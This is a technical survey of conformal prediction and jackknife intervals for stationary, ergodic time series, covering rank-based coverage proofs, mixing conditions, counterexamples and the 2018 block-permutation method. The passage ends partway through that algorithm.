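# Conformal and jackknife prediction intervals for stationary, ergodic time series

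## What conformal and jackknife intervals assume about the data

A prediction interval is a range of values, computed from existing data, that should contain a future outcome with a stated probability. For example, a forecaster who expects 3 per cent inflation next quarter might give a 90 per cent prediction interval of 1.8 to 4.2 per cent. The classical method is to assume that a statistical model is correct and calculate the interval's width from the model's error distribution. Conformal prediction and the jackknife use past forecast errors instead. If nine out of ten past forecasts missed by less than 1.2 points, 1.2 points is the natural half-width for the next interval, even if the forecasting model is crude.

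Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s on. The jackknife, which evaluates a method by leaving out one observation at a time, is older. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, trace it to work by Quenouille and Tukey in the 1940s and 1950s, and its use for calibrating predictions to the 1970s. Both approaches assume very little about the forecasting model, but the standard proofs assume that the order of the observations carries no information. That assumption is a poor fit for time series, where the order carries a great deal of information. The usual candidate to replace it is stationarity together with ergodicity.

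### Coverage and scores

The data are $n$ pairs $(X_1,Y_1),\dots,(X_n,Y_n)$, where $X_i$ holds the predictors and $Y_i$ the outcome. The forecaster also knows the next predictor $X_{n+1}$ but not the next outcome $Y_{n+1}$. In a time series the index counts periods, and $X_i$ contains only things known before period $i$, often earlier outcomes. From all this the forecaster computes a set $C(X_{n+1})$, usually an interval. Its coverage is the probability that it contains $Y_{n+1}$, and the aim is

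$$P\{Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha,$$

with $\alpha=0.1$ for a 90 per cent interval.

This is marginal coverage, meaning that the probability averages over both the $n$ past observations and the new one. Conditional coverage instead fixes either the observed sample (training-conditional coverage) or the new predictor value (test-conditional coverage). If a fifth of all periods are turbulent, an interval that covers 97 per cent of outcomes in calm periods but only 62 per cent in turbulent ones still has marginal coverage of 90 per cent. When the predictor takes only a few values, a forecaster can correct this imbalance by calibrating separately for each value. For continuous predictors, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that no method can guarantee test-conditional coverage for every distribution and still return informative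 sets.

A score measures how badly an outcome misses its forecast. With a fitted forecasting rule $\hat\mu$, the common choice is the absolute residual $|y-\hat\mu(x)|$. Dividing it by an estimate of the local spread gives intervals that widen where the data are noisier. The choice of score affects the width and shape of the intervals but not the marginal coverage guarantee, so a bad model makes the intervals wider without lowering the guaranteed coverage.

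### Three algorithms

Let $\mathcal A$ be the fitting method, which turns a data set into a forecasting rule, and let $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The naive interval fits $\hat\mu$ to all $n$ observations and takes a high quantile of the residuals from that fit. It tends to be too narrow because a flexible model fits its training points more closely than a new one. Each algorithm below is designed to avoid this problem.

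Full conformal prediction puts the new point into the fit along with the old ones, using a guessed outcome $y$:

1. Fit $\hat\mu^y$ to the $n$ observations plus the guessed point $(X_{n+1},y)$.
2. Compute the scores $R_i^y=|Y_i-\hat\mu^y(X_i)|$ for $i\le n$, and $R_{n+1}^y=|y-\hat\mu^y(X_{n+1})|$.
3. Keep $y$ if fewer than $k$ of the $n$ past scores lie strictly below $R_{n+1}^y$.
4. Repeat for every candidate $y$. The values that survive form $C(X_{n+1})$.

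Many papers write step 3 with a p-value,
$$\pi(y)=\frac{1+\#\{i\le n: R_i^y\ge R_{n+1}^y\}}{n+1},$$
and keep $y$ when $\pi(y)>\alpha$, which is the same rule. The drawback is the amount of computation, since every candidate needs its own fit.

Split conformal prediction needs a single fit but gives up part of the sample:

1. Set aside $m$ of the $n$ observations for calibration and fit $\hat\mu$ to the other $n-m$.
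2. Compute the absolute residuals of $\hat\mu$ on the $m$ calibration points.
3. Let $\hat q$ be the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$-th smallest of them, and return $\hat\mu(X_{n+1})\pm\hat q$.

If the rank in step 3 exceeds $m$, the half-width is infinite and the interval is the whole line.

The jackknife interval uses every observation both for fitting and for measuring error, at the cost of $n+1$ fits:

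1. For each $i\le n$, fit $\hat\mu_{-i}$ to all observations except the $i$-th, and compute the leave-one-out error $|Y_i-\hat\mu_{-i}(X_i)|$.
2. Fit $\hat\mu$ to all $n$ observations.
3. Return $\hat\mu(X_{n+1})$ plus or minus the $k$-th smallest leave-one-out error.

### The rank argument

Random variables $S_1,\dots,S_{n+1}$ are exchangeable if $(S_1,\dots,S_{n+1})$ and $(S_{\pi(1)},\dots,S_{\pi(n+1)})$ have the same joint distribution for every permutation $\pi$. Independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d.) are exchangeable, and draws without replacement from a finite list are too, although they are not independent.

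Take $n+1$ exchangeable scores and suppose for now that no two are equal. All $(n+1)!$ orderings are then equally likely. The last score takes a given rank $r$ in $n!$ of them, one for each arrangement of the other scores, so

$$P(S_{n+1}\text{ has rank }r)=\frac{n!}{(n+1)!}=\frac1{n+1}.$$

The set contains $Y_{n+1}$ exactly when the rank of $S_{n+1}$ is at most $k$. Its coverage is therefore $k/(n+1)$, and since rounding up adds less than one,

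$$1-\alpha\ \le\ \frac{\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil}{n+1}\ <\ 1-\alpha+\frac1{n+1}.$$

Ties between scores weaken only the upper bound on coverage. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) breaks ties by adding a tiny independent random amount to each score, which makes the ranks uniform again. A score whose rank is then at most $k$ has fewer than $k$ of the original scores strictly below it, so the set still contains the outcome at least as often as before. Angelopoulos and colleagues loosen the upper bound by adding the probability that the new score ties with an old one.

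Suppose a forecaster has nine calibration errors, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.3, and a forecast of 5.0 for the next period. With $\alpha=0.1$ the required rank is $\lceil0.9\times10\rceil=9$, so the half-width is the largest error, 2.3, and the interval runs from 2.7 to 7.3. It misses only if the tenth error is the largest of the ten, which has probability one in ten. A target of 85 per cent gives the same interval, because $\lceil8.5\rceil$ is also 9, and the upper bound on coverage allows for the extra five percentage points. A target of 95 per cent gives the whole real line, since a finite interval at that level requires at least 19 past errors.

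The exact 90 per cent in this example is an average over samples of nine. For i.i.d. scores with a continuous distribution, the coverage given the nine observed errors has the same distribution as the largest of nine independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so it falls below 80 per cent with probability $0.8^9$, about 13 per cent. More generally, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for split conformal prediction with $m$ calibration points, if $(1-\alpha)(m+1)$ is a whole number, training-conditional coverage follows a Beta distribution with mean $1-\alpha$ and variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(m+2)$. With 999 calibration points, its standard deviation is just under one percentage point.

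Exchangeability alone does not guarantee this concentration. If ten fixed scores arrive in random order, the first nine determine the tenth, so conditional coverage is either zero or one, although marginal coverage is still 90 per cent. The Beta law does not carry over to full conformal prediction either. For i.i.d. data with continuously distributed predictors, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a highly artificial score for which conditional coverage is zero with probability close to $\alpha$.

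### The fitting method must ignore order too

The rank argument is about scores, and the assumption is about data. Something has to connect them. In full conformal prediction only the fit with the true value $y=Y_{n+1}$ matters for coverage, since the question is whether that value survives. Permute the $n+1$ data points. If the fitting method returns the same rule for the permuted data, the scores undergo the same permutation and nothing else changes, so exchangeable data give exchangeable scores. The condition is

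$$\mathcal A(Z_{\pi(1)},\dots,Z_{\pi(n+1)})=\mathcal A(Z_1,\dots,Z_{n+1})\quad\text{for every permutation }\pi,$$

with $Z_i=(X_i,Y_i)$. Ordinary least squares satisfies it. A regression that gives recent observations more weight does not, and forecasters often have good reason to prefer one.

If the fitting method is not symmetric in the data points, coverage can be zero even for i.i.d. data. Suppose the method fits a curve exactly through every point except the last one in the list. In full conformal prediction, all $n$ past scores are then zero, so the prediction set contains only the curve's value at $X_{n+1}$. A continuous outcome equals that value with probability zero. Split conformal prediction does not need symmetry, because it fits $\hat\mu$ on separate data. Given that training data, $\hat\mu$ is a fixed function, so exchangeable points yield exchangeable scores.

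The jackknife satisfies neither version of the argument. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* locates the trouble in a mismatch of sample sizes:

 the rule at the centre of the interval uses $n$ observations and each leave-one-out rule uses $n-1$, so, as that 2020 paper explains, the new error is not quite comparable with the old ones. Usually the difference is negligible. It need not be. Barber and colleagues prove that jackknife coverage can be exactly zero for i.i.d. data, using a fitting method that is always less accurate with $n$ observations than with $n-1$. A caricature shows how: let outcomes lie between −1 and 1, and let the method forecast 0 from $n-1$ observations and 10 from $n$. Every leave-one-out error is at most 1, the interval lies between 9 and 11, and it never contains an outcome.

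The same paper reports extremely poor jackknife coverage even for plain least squares when the sample size is close to the number of predictors. It proposes the jackknife+, which replaces the single central forecast with the $n$ leave-one-out forecasts at $X_{n+1}$ and guarantees coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$ for exchangeable data. The ordinary jackknife has coverage close to $1-\alpha$ if deleting one observation hardly changes the forecast, a property known as deletion stability. Time series pose a separate problem because the neighbours of the omitted observation, which are dependent on it, stay in the fit.

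### What reordering does to a time series

The simplest dependent series is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1),

$$Y_t=\rho Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad |\rho|<1,$$

where the shocks $\varepsilon_t$ are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Once the series has settled into its long-run distribution, neighbours have correlation $\rho$ and values two steps apart have correlation $\rho^2$. Swap the second and third of three consecutive values. The first two entries of the list now have correlation $\rho^2$ where they had $\rho$ before. With $\rho=0.8$ that is 0.64 against 0.8, so the joint distribution has changed. Exchangeability would require $\rho=\rho^2$, which for $|\rho|<1$ leaves only $\rho=0$.

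The rank argument holds whenever the scores are exchangeable, even if the data are serially correlated. A forecaster who knew $\rho$ and predicted $\rho Y_{t-1}$ would make errors $\varepsilon_t$, which are i.i.d., so split conformal intervals would have their exact coverage. With any other coefficient $a$, the error is $(\rho-a)Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, which keeps some of the dependence in the data. In practice, forecasters estimate their models and usually get them somewhat wrong, so the scores are normally dependent.

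Lagged predictors break exchangeability even in an i.i.d. series. When each value is regressed on the previous one, the data points $(Y_0,Y_1)$ and $(Y_1,Y_2)$ share a value, while $(Y_0,Y_1)$ and $(Y_2,Y_3)$ do not. The data points are therefore not exchangeable, even if the regression treats them symmetrically.

How far a series is from exchangeable also depends on which reorderings one considers. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, point out that swapping two noisy observations may be almost undetectable, while a full shuffle of the same series is easy to detect. They separate two sources of failure, dependence between observations and drift in their distribution. Stationarity rules out only drift. In their study of drift in Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90 per cent target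 over a substantial stretch of time.

### Stationarity, ergodicity and mixing

A series is strictly stationary if shifting it in time leaves every joint distribution unchanged, so that $(Y_1,\dots,Y_j)$ and $(Y_{1+h},\dots,Y_{j+h})$ have the same distribution for all $j$ and $h$. The AR(1) is stationary if its first value comes from the long-run distribution, which is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/(1-\rho^2)$. A random walk, the case $\rho=1$, is not stationary because its variance grows with every step.

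Ergodicity concerns what one realisation reveals. A stationary series is ergodic if every event that a time shift leaves unchanged has probability zero or one. In practical terms, long-run averages along a single realisation converge to expectations,

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n f(Y_t)\ \longrightarrow\ E\,f(Y_1),$$

for every function $f$ with a finite expectation, and likewise for functions of several neighbouring values. The stationary AR(1) is ergodic. For a series that is not, toss a fair coin once and write down the result for ever, so that the series is all zeros or all ones. It is stationary, but its average is 0 or 1 and never the expectation of one half.

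Ergodicity does not require dependence to fade. Consider the series 0, 1, 0, 1, …, with a coin toss to decide whether it starts at 0 or at 1. It is stationary and ergodic, and its averages converge to one half, yet a single observation fixes the whole future. To exclude such cases, theorists use mixing coefficients. The β-mixing coefficient at separation $\tau$ is

$$\beta(\tau)=E\Big[\sup_B\big|P(B\mid \dots,Y_{-1},Y_0)-P(B)\big|\Big],$$

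where $B$ runs over events that depend only on $Y_\tau,Y_{\tau+1},\dots$. It measures how much knowledge of the past changes the probabilities of events at least $\tau$ steps ahead. The series is β-mixing if $\beta(\tau)\to0$. Every β-mixing series is ergodic, as Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, note. The alternating series shows that the converse fails, since its coefficient is one half at every separation.

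For the AR(1) the coefficient has a simple bound. The future depends on the past only through $Y_0$, and the mutual information between $Y_0$ and $Y_\tau$, two normal variables with correlation $\rho^\tau$, is $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^{2\tau})$. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by information, then gives

$$\beta(\tau)\le\sqrt{-\tfrac14\log(1-\rho^{2\tau})}\approx\tfrac12|\rho|^\tau$$

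for large $\tau$. With $\rho=0.8$ the bound is about 0.054 at ten steps and 0.006 at twenty.

### A different assumption, not a weaker one

An infinite exchangeable sequence is always stationary but need not be ergodic, so stationarity and ergodicity together are not a relaxation of exchangeability. Hamdan (2019), in *Ergodic quasi-exchangeable stationary processes are isomorphic to Bernoulli processes*, gives a one-line proof of stationarity, which moves each of the first $n$ variables one place along, sends the last to the front, and places no restriction on the variable that wrapped around. The joint distribution of the remaining variables is then invariant under a shift.

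| Sequence | Exchangeable | Stationary | Ergodic | β-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. draws | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Equally correlated normal variables, correlation above 0 and below 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| One coin toss, repeated for ever | yes | yes | no | no |
| Stationary AR(1), $\rho\ne0$ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Alternating 0 and 1, random start | no | yes | yes | no |
| Random walk | no | no | no | no |

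The equally correlated normal variables can be written as $Y_i=\sqrt r\,Z+\sqrt{1-r}\,\varepsilon_i$, where $Z$ and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent standard normal variables and $0<r<1$. Kuchibhotla uses a shared term of this kind to show that exchangeable variables can be dependent. Any two of the $Y_i$ have correlation $r$, however far apart they are, so their order is irrelevant. But their average converges to $\sqrt r\,Z$, which differs between realisations, rather than to their expectation of zero.

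Conformal intervals work well for this sequence. Given $Z$, the observations are i.i.d., so past errors have the same distribution as the next one, and the interval adjusts to the value of $Z$. By contrast, the fixed interval $\pm1.645$, which is the correct 90 per cent range for a standard normal variable, covers only about 63 per cent of outcomes when $r=0.5$ and $Z=2$. The rank argument does not require averages to converge to expectations, which they fail to do for this sequence.

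In the AR(1), by contrast, the order of the observations matters, so the uniform-rank argument does not apply. But we can estimate the distribution of a fixed forecasting rule's errors from a long enough stretch of one realisation. A quantile of past errors can then approach the right value even though the next error's rank is not uniform in any finite sample.

For infinite sequences the two assumptions overlap only in the i.i.d. case. The reason is de Finetti's theorem: an infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, as if nature first drew a distribution at random and then sampled from it independently for ever. The share of observations that fall in any set converges to that set's probability under the distribution drawn. *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem* derives the result for zeros and ones in just this way,

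 with that 2021 paper identifying the random limit of the averages as the source of the mixture. If the sequence is also ergodic, the limit cannot be random, so there is only one distribution to draw and the observations are i.i.d. *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) has the same fact in a more abstract form: an infinite exchangeable sequence is i.i.d. once one conditions on its shift-invariant events, and under ergodicity those events carry no information.

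De Finetti's representation holds for infinite exchangeable sequences but can fail for finite ones. For example, it fails for draws without replacement from a short list, which are exchangeable but negatively correlated. Terms of an infinite exchangeable sequence cannot be negatively correlated.

In *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025) apply the full conformal algorithm under both assumptions and obtain different guarantees. With exchangeable data and a symmetric fit, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ at every sample size. With a stationary, ergodic series, they obtain $1-\alpha$ only in the limit, assuming that the estimated parameters and model weights converge as the sample grows. Ergodicity gives no rate for that limit, and Shalizi and Kontorovich stress that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Bounds on the coverage lost at a given sample size therefore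 use mixing coefficients.

Their paper also suggests that assuming ergodicity excludes little when a forecaster has only one series. Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, with de Finetti's theorem as a special case, and any single realisation comes from just one component. A forecaster with one history of inflation will never observe the other components. Shalizi and Kontorovich argue that the sensible target for such a forecaster is long-run performance along the realised path, where the series behaves as an ergodic one.

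## A fixed forecasting rule on a stationary series (work before 2018)

The simplest case for a stationary series is a forecasting rule chosen before the data arrive, which can be as crude as "next month's inflation will equal this month's". The rule $\mu$ has score $S_t=|Y_t-\mu(X_t)|$ in period $t$, where $X_t$ may hold the last $w$ observations. Because there is nothing to fit, full conformal prediction, split conformal prediction and the jackknife all give the same interval, $\mu(X_{n+1})\pm\hat q_n$, where $\hat q_n$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ past scores and $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ as before.

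A forecasting rule that refits a model still counts as fixed if it always refits in the same way on a window of the same length. For example, an autoregression estimated on the latest 30 months always applies the same function to those 30 months. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, use this fact to analyse a method from 1971 that runs the forecasting procedure through the history, collects its out-of-sample errors, and puts their quantiles around the next forecast. A rule that uses an expanding window isn't fixed in this sense, because its estimation error shrinks as the window grows, so early and late errors have different distributions. Lee and Scholtes also allow expert judgement as a rule, but their proof then requires experts who would always respond to the same data in the same way.

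### From past scores to coverage

Let $F(s)=P(S_t\le s)$ be the distribution function of the scores. Suppose that $F$ is continuous and that $q$ is the only point with $F(q)=1-\alpha$. For a stationary, ergodic series, the proof that coverage tends to $1-\alpha$ has four steps.

1. *The scores are stationary and ergodic.* Each score is the same function of a stretch of the series, so shifting the series shifts the scores. An event about the scores that a shift leaves unchanged is also such an event about the series, and therefore has probability zero or one.

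2. *The empirical distribution converges.* Fix a number $s$ and record a 1 for each score at or below $s$ and a 0 for each score above it. The ergodic theorem says that the average of these records converges to its expectation with probability one:
$$\hat F_n(s)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \mathbf 1\{S_t\le s\}\ \longrightarrow\ F(s).$$

3. *The quantile converges.* For any $\varepsilon>0$, $F(q-\varepsilon)<1-\alpha<F(q+\varepsilon)$. By step 2, the share of past scores at or below $q-\varepsilon$ eventually stays under $1-\alpha$, and the share at or below $q+\varepsilon$ eventually stays above $k/n$, which tends to $1-\alpha$. So $\hat q_n$ ends up between $q-\varepsilon$ and $q+\varepsilon$.

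4. *Coverage converges.* The next score depends on the past scores, so it is not independent of $\hat q_n$. But the following bounds hold under any dependence:
$$F(q-\varepsilon)-P(\hat q_n<q-\varepsilon)\ \le\ P(S_{n+1}\le\hat q_n)\ \le\ F(q+\varepsilon)+P(\hat q_n>q+\varepsilon).$$
They use stationarity, which gives $S_{n+1}$ the distribution $F$. As $n$ grows, the two probabilities involving $\hat q_n$ vanish. Then let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. Since $F$ is continuous, both bounds tend to $F(q)=1-\alpha$.

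The continuity of $F$ matters only in the last step. Jumps in $F$ can push limiting coverage above the target but not below it. For example, if a rule is exactly right in 95 per cent of periods, as a forecast of "no rain" might be in a dry place, the 90 per cent quantile of its scores is zero, and an interval of width zero covers 95 per cent of outcomes. The uniqueness of $q$ matters less. If $F$ is flat at height $1-\alpha$, $\hat q_n$ may keep moving within the flat stretch, but no scores fall there, so coverage still converges. Lee and Scholtes exclude both complications by assuming a positive, finite density near the quantile.

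None of the four steps requires the forecasting rule to be accurate. In one of Lee and Scholtes's simulations, the data followed an AR(1) with coefficient 0.85, and every forecast was too high by one standard deviation of the shocks. With 120 observations and a 30-observation window, the forecaster had 90 past errors. Nominal 80 per cent intervals covered 59 per cent of outcomes one step ahead when computed from the model's variance formula, and 78 per cent when computed from the quantiles of past errors. Lee and Scholtes use separate upper and lower quantiles of the signed errors, so their intervals also shift to correct the bias. An interval based on absolute errors stays centred on the biased forecast and has to widen instead.

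### What ergodicity adds

If a series is stationary but not ergodic, the averages in step 2 still converge, but the limit may differ between realisations. Gaenssler and Wellner (2006), in *Glivenko–Cantelli Theorems*, describe H. G. Tucker's 1959 result that, for any strictly stationary series, the empirical distribution function converges uniformly in $s$, with probability one, to a distribution function $F_\omega$ that may be random. If the series is also ergodic, $F_\omega$ equals $F$.

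A random limit does not harm marginal coverage, because the interval adjusts to the realised regime, as it does for the equally correlated normal variables. If a single initial coin toss decides whether a rule's errors are normal with standard deviation 1 or 3, the half-width of the 90 per cent interval converges to 1.64 in the quiet regime and 4.93 in the noisy one. The limiting interval covers 90 per cent of outcomes in each regime, and therefore 90 per cent overall.

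In general, $\hat q_n$ converges to the quantile of the realised regime, and the four steps apply within that regime. For a fixed rule, stationarity alone therefore gives limiting marginal coverage of $1-\alpha$ if the scores have a continuous distribution within each regime. Continuity of the overall distribution is not enough, because if a single score is drawn from a continuous distribution and repeated forever, the interval's coverage is 1 rather than $1-\alpha$.

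Ergodicity makes the limiting half-width a constant. It also lets estimated coefficients converge to constants, which matters when the forecaster estimates the rule from the same series.

### Strict and weak stationarity

Many time-series methods need only weak stationarity, which requires means, variances and covariances to stay constant over time. Qu and colleagues point out that weak stationarity alone cannot guarantee the coverage of prediction intervals, even in a linear model with known coefficients, because apart from these moments, the next outcome's distribution may differ arbitrarily from that of past outcomes.

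Coverage can fall almost to zero even when the means, variances and covariances of the errors are constant over time. Suppose a rule's errors are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Up to period $n$, each error is zero with probability 0.95 and $\pm\sqrt{20}$ with probability 0.025 each. The error in period $n+1$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The 90 per cent quantile of past absolute errors is zero unless an unusually large share of them are nonzero, but the next error is never zero. With 200 past errors, the interval covers less than 1 per cent of the time, and coverage tends to zero as $n$ grows.

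Normal series are an exception. Their means and covariances determine every joint distribution, so a weakly stationary normal series is strictly stationary too.

### A guarantee without a rate

The proof does not show how large $n$ has to be, and no general answer exists. For example, a rule's scores could climb from 0 to 9,999 in steps of 1 and then restart from 0, with the starting point drawn uniformly at random. The series is stationary because every score is uniform on the 10,000 values and each score determines the next. It is ergodic because an event that a shift leaves unchanged must contain either all 10,000 starting points or none.

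Suppose the forecaster has 200 past scores and wants a 90 per cent interval. The required rank is $\lceil0.9\times201\rceil=181$, so the interval covers the next observation if fewer than 181 of the past scores lie below its score, $v$.

- If $v\ge200$, the 200 past scores are $v-200,\dots,v-1$. All of them lie below $v$, and the interval misses.
- If $v<200$, the series restarted recently. The $v$ scores since the restart, $0,\dots,v-1$, lie below $v$. The other $200-v$ come from the top of the previous climb and lie above it. The interval covers if $v\le180$.

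The interval therefore covers for $v=0,1,\dots,180$, which is 181 values out of 10,000. Its coverage is 1.81 per cent.

The same count with $n$ past scores, for any $n$ up to 9,999, gives coverage of $\lceil0.9(n+1)\rceil/10{,}000$. That is 9 per cent with 1,000 scores and 45 per cent with 5,000. Coverage reaches 90 per cent only when the history contains nearly a full cycle. With 200 scores and a cycle of length $N$, coverage is $181/N$, which falls as the cycle gets longer. So for any given sample size, some stationary, ergodic series has coverage arbitrarily close to zero. This does not depend on the scores being whole numbers. Adding an independent uniform number between 0 and 1 to each score makes the distribution continuous without changing the order of any two scores from the same cycle, so the counts stay the same.

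Mixing conditions exclude the sawtooth, whose β-mixing coefficient is 0.9999 at every separation. Under such conditions, Lee and Scholtes show that the error in the estimated quantile shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

Slowly drifting scores are common. Lee and Scholtes studied nine monthly real exchange rates (exchange rates adjusted for price levels) against the US dollar, using 120 months at a time to build 80 per cent intervals for the following month. Intervals based on the past errors of AR(1) forecasts covered between 76 and 84 per cent of outcomes, depending on the currency. Intervals based on the quantiles of the exchange rate itself, which amounts to always forecasting the same number, covered between 38 and 68 per cent. Economists disagree about whether real exchange rates are stationary. If they are, the theorem applies to both methods, but 120 months is far too short for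 the second. The AR(1) scores are less persistent because a forecast that tracks the series removes most of the slow movement from its errors.

Persistence also helps explain why coverage tends to fall at longer horizons. In Lee and Scholtes's simulations with a correctly specified AR(1) and normal shocks, coverage of the 80 per cent intervals was 78 per cent one step ahead and 73 per cent ten steps ahead. Even when the model is known exactly, consecutive ten-step errors share nine of their ten shocks.

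### Andrews's end-of-sample test

The econometrician Donald Andrews used much the same reasoning in 2003 to test whether a relationship had broken down at the very end of a sample. Standard tests rely on approximations that need many observations on both sides of the break, so they are no use when a model is suspected of failing only three months ago. Andrews computed a test statistic from the last few periods and compared it with its values over earlier stretches of the same length. If the relationship is stable and the data are stationary, the last value should look like a typical earlier one.

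This use of earlier periods replaces a theoretical distribution for the statistic, as Cao and Dowd (2019) explain in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*. Andrews applied the approach to least squares, instrumental variables and the generalised method of moments (GMM), which includes both. Andrews and Kim (2003), in *End-of-Sample Cointegration Breakdown Tests*, extended it to cointegrated series, which wander individually but keep a stable relationship to each other. Their theory keeps the length of the suspect period fixed while the total sample grows, and they illustrate the tests with the breakdown of interest rate parity in the Asian financial crisis of 1997.

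The link to prediction intervals is clearest when the suspect period is a single observation, the coefficients are known and the statistic is the absolute residual. The test then rejects stability when the last absolute residual is unusually large compared with the earlier ones. Apart from how the rank is rounded, the outcomes it would not reject form the interval $\mu(X_{n+1})\pm\hat q_n$ around the forecast.

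Because Andrews also had to handle estimated coefficients, his proof adds a smoothness condition to the four steps above. Under this condition, residuals at the estimated coefficients behave like residuals at the coefficients' limits. Qu and colleagues adapted this proof to full conformal intervals in 2025, with a similar condition.

The test has narrower guarantees than conformal methods. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, note that Andrews's theory is purely asymptotic, with no exact result for exchangeable data. It also assumes a correctly specified model with few parameters. Using the ergodic theorem makes the guarantees asymptotic, but it doesn't require this assumption about the model, since the four steps don't depend on whether the forecasting rule is correct.

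### Conditional coverage and the limits of forecasting

These results all concern marginal coverage. For example, if a rule always forecasts zero for a Gaussian AR(1) with $\rho=0.8$ and marginal standard deviation 1, the half-width of its 90 per cent interval converges to 1.645. This interval covers the next outcome with probability above 99 per cent if the latest value was 0, but only 53 per cent if it was 2, because the next outcome is then centred on 1.6. More data will not change these figures, because the interval pools errors regardless of the latest value.

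A forecaster could instead try to learn the distribution of the next outcome given everything observed so far. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, prove that no method can do this for every stationary, ergodic series, even if the values are only zeros and ones. For any method of estimating the probability that the next value is 1, there is a stationary, ergodic series on which, with probability at least 1/8, the estimate is wrong by about 1/4 or more infinitely often. The result goes back to David Bailey's 1976 thesis, and the proof simplifies a construction by Boris Ryabko.

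The construction uses a hidden counter that moves from 0 to 1 to 2. From any state from 2 up, it either climbs by one or falls back to 0, each with probability one half. The forecaster sees only a label for each state, which is 0 for states 0 and 1, and 1 for the even states from 2 up. The labels of the odd states from 3 up are chosen later. When the counter first reaches state $2k$, the forecaster has never seen the label of state $2k+1$. If that label is 1, the next value is 1 with probability one half; if it is 0, the next value is certain to be 0, because state 0 is also labelled 0. For every $k$, an adversary who knows the forecasting method works out whether its estimate of the probability of a 1 is more likely to be above or below 1/4, and picks the label that makes the likelier estimate wrong. Because the counter starts at 0 with probability 1/4, each choice makes the forecaster's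 estimate wrong with probability at least 1/8.

The argument also applies to prediction intervals of the form $0\pm c$, with $c$ chosen from the whole history, if independent uniform noise between 0 and 1 is added to each label. When the counter first reaches state $2k$, the next outcome is uniform on either $[0,1)$ or $[0,2)$, depending on the unseen label. If the forecaster tends to choose $c\ge1$, the adversary picks the first case, and coverage given the past is 100 per cent. If $c<1$ is more likely, the adversary picks the second, and coverage is below 50 per cent. No rule for choosing $c$ makes conditional coverage converge to 90 per cent along almost every realisation. Fast mixing does not prevent this, since the counter returns to 0 every four periods on average and its dependence on the past decays exponentially fast.

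The theorem rules out an interval that, for all ergodic series, adapts to the true conditional distribution and is eventually right at every step. Other kinds of interval can still have conditional coverage. In this example, the fixed interval from 0.1 to 1.9 has conditional coverage of exactly 90 per cent in every period, although it is twice as wide as necessary whenever the next label is certain.

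A forecasting rule can be right at most steps. The traps in the construction become rare, since the counter visits state $2k$ only once in $4^k$ periods on average. *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series* (Morvai, Yakowitz and Algoet, 1997) gives a method that works for every stationary series if only convergence in probability is required. The method rounds the data, searches backwards for earlier stretches that match the most recent one, and uses the values that followed them to estimate the next value's distribution. As the sample grows, the rounding becomes finer, the stretches longer and the required matches more numerous. If the conditional distributions are continuous, an interval between two quantiles of this estimate has conditional coverage close to $1-\alpha$ with probability approaching one.

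This guarantee has no convergence rate either. Morvai and colleagues call it hopeless to seek one for all stationary, ergodic series without prior information that narrows the class. Researchers usually narrow it by assuming mixing conditions, but Morvai and colleagues observed in 1997 that there was essentially no way to test whether a series satisfies them.

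## Permuting blocks of time instead of single observations (2018)

Most forecasters estimate a model on the same series whose errors they rank, rather than using a rule fixed in advance, and many need a prediction set for several future periods at once. *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2018) handled both problems by recasting conformal prediction as a randomisation test. Such a test computes a statistic from the data in their original order and again from rearranged data, and rejects a hypothesis if the original value is unusually large compared with the rearranged ones. Here the hypothesis is that the next outcome equals a candidate value $y$, and the prediction set contains every candidate the test does not reject.

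Ordinary full conformal prediction is a test of this kind that uses every possible ordering. Most orderings destroy the dependence in a time series, so the 2018 method allows only those that move long stretches of the series together, so that almost all neighbouring observations stay adjacent. Dashevskiy and Luo proposed a blocking scheme for forecasts of network traffic in 2008, but gave no theoretical results.

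### The algorithm

Suppose the forecaster has observed $n$ periods and wants a prediction set for the next $h$. Let $T=n+h$, and let $b\ge h$ be a block length that divides $T$, which gives $K=T/b$ blocks.

1. Add a candidate path $y=(y_{n+1},\dots,y_{n+h})$ to the sample. Call the result $Z$.
2. Fit the model to all $T$ periods and compute the residuals $e_1,\dots,e_T$.
3. Compute a score $S(Z)$ from the last $h$ residuals, such as the sum of their absolute values.
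4. Shift the whole series by $0,b,2b,\dots,(K-1)b$ places, moving whatever falls off one end to the other. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each shifted series $Z^{\pi}$.
5. Compute the p-value, which is the share of the $K$ arrangements that score at least as high as the original:
$$\hat p(y)=\frac1K\sum_{\pi}\mathbf 1\{S(Z^{\pi})\ge S(Z)\}.$$
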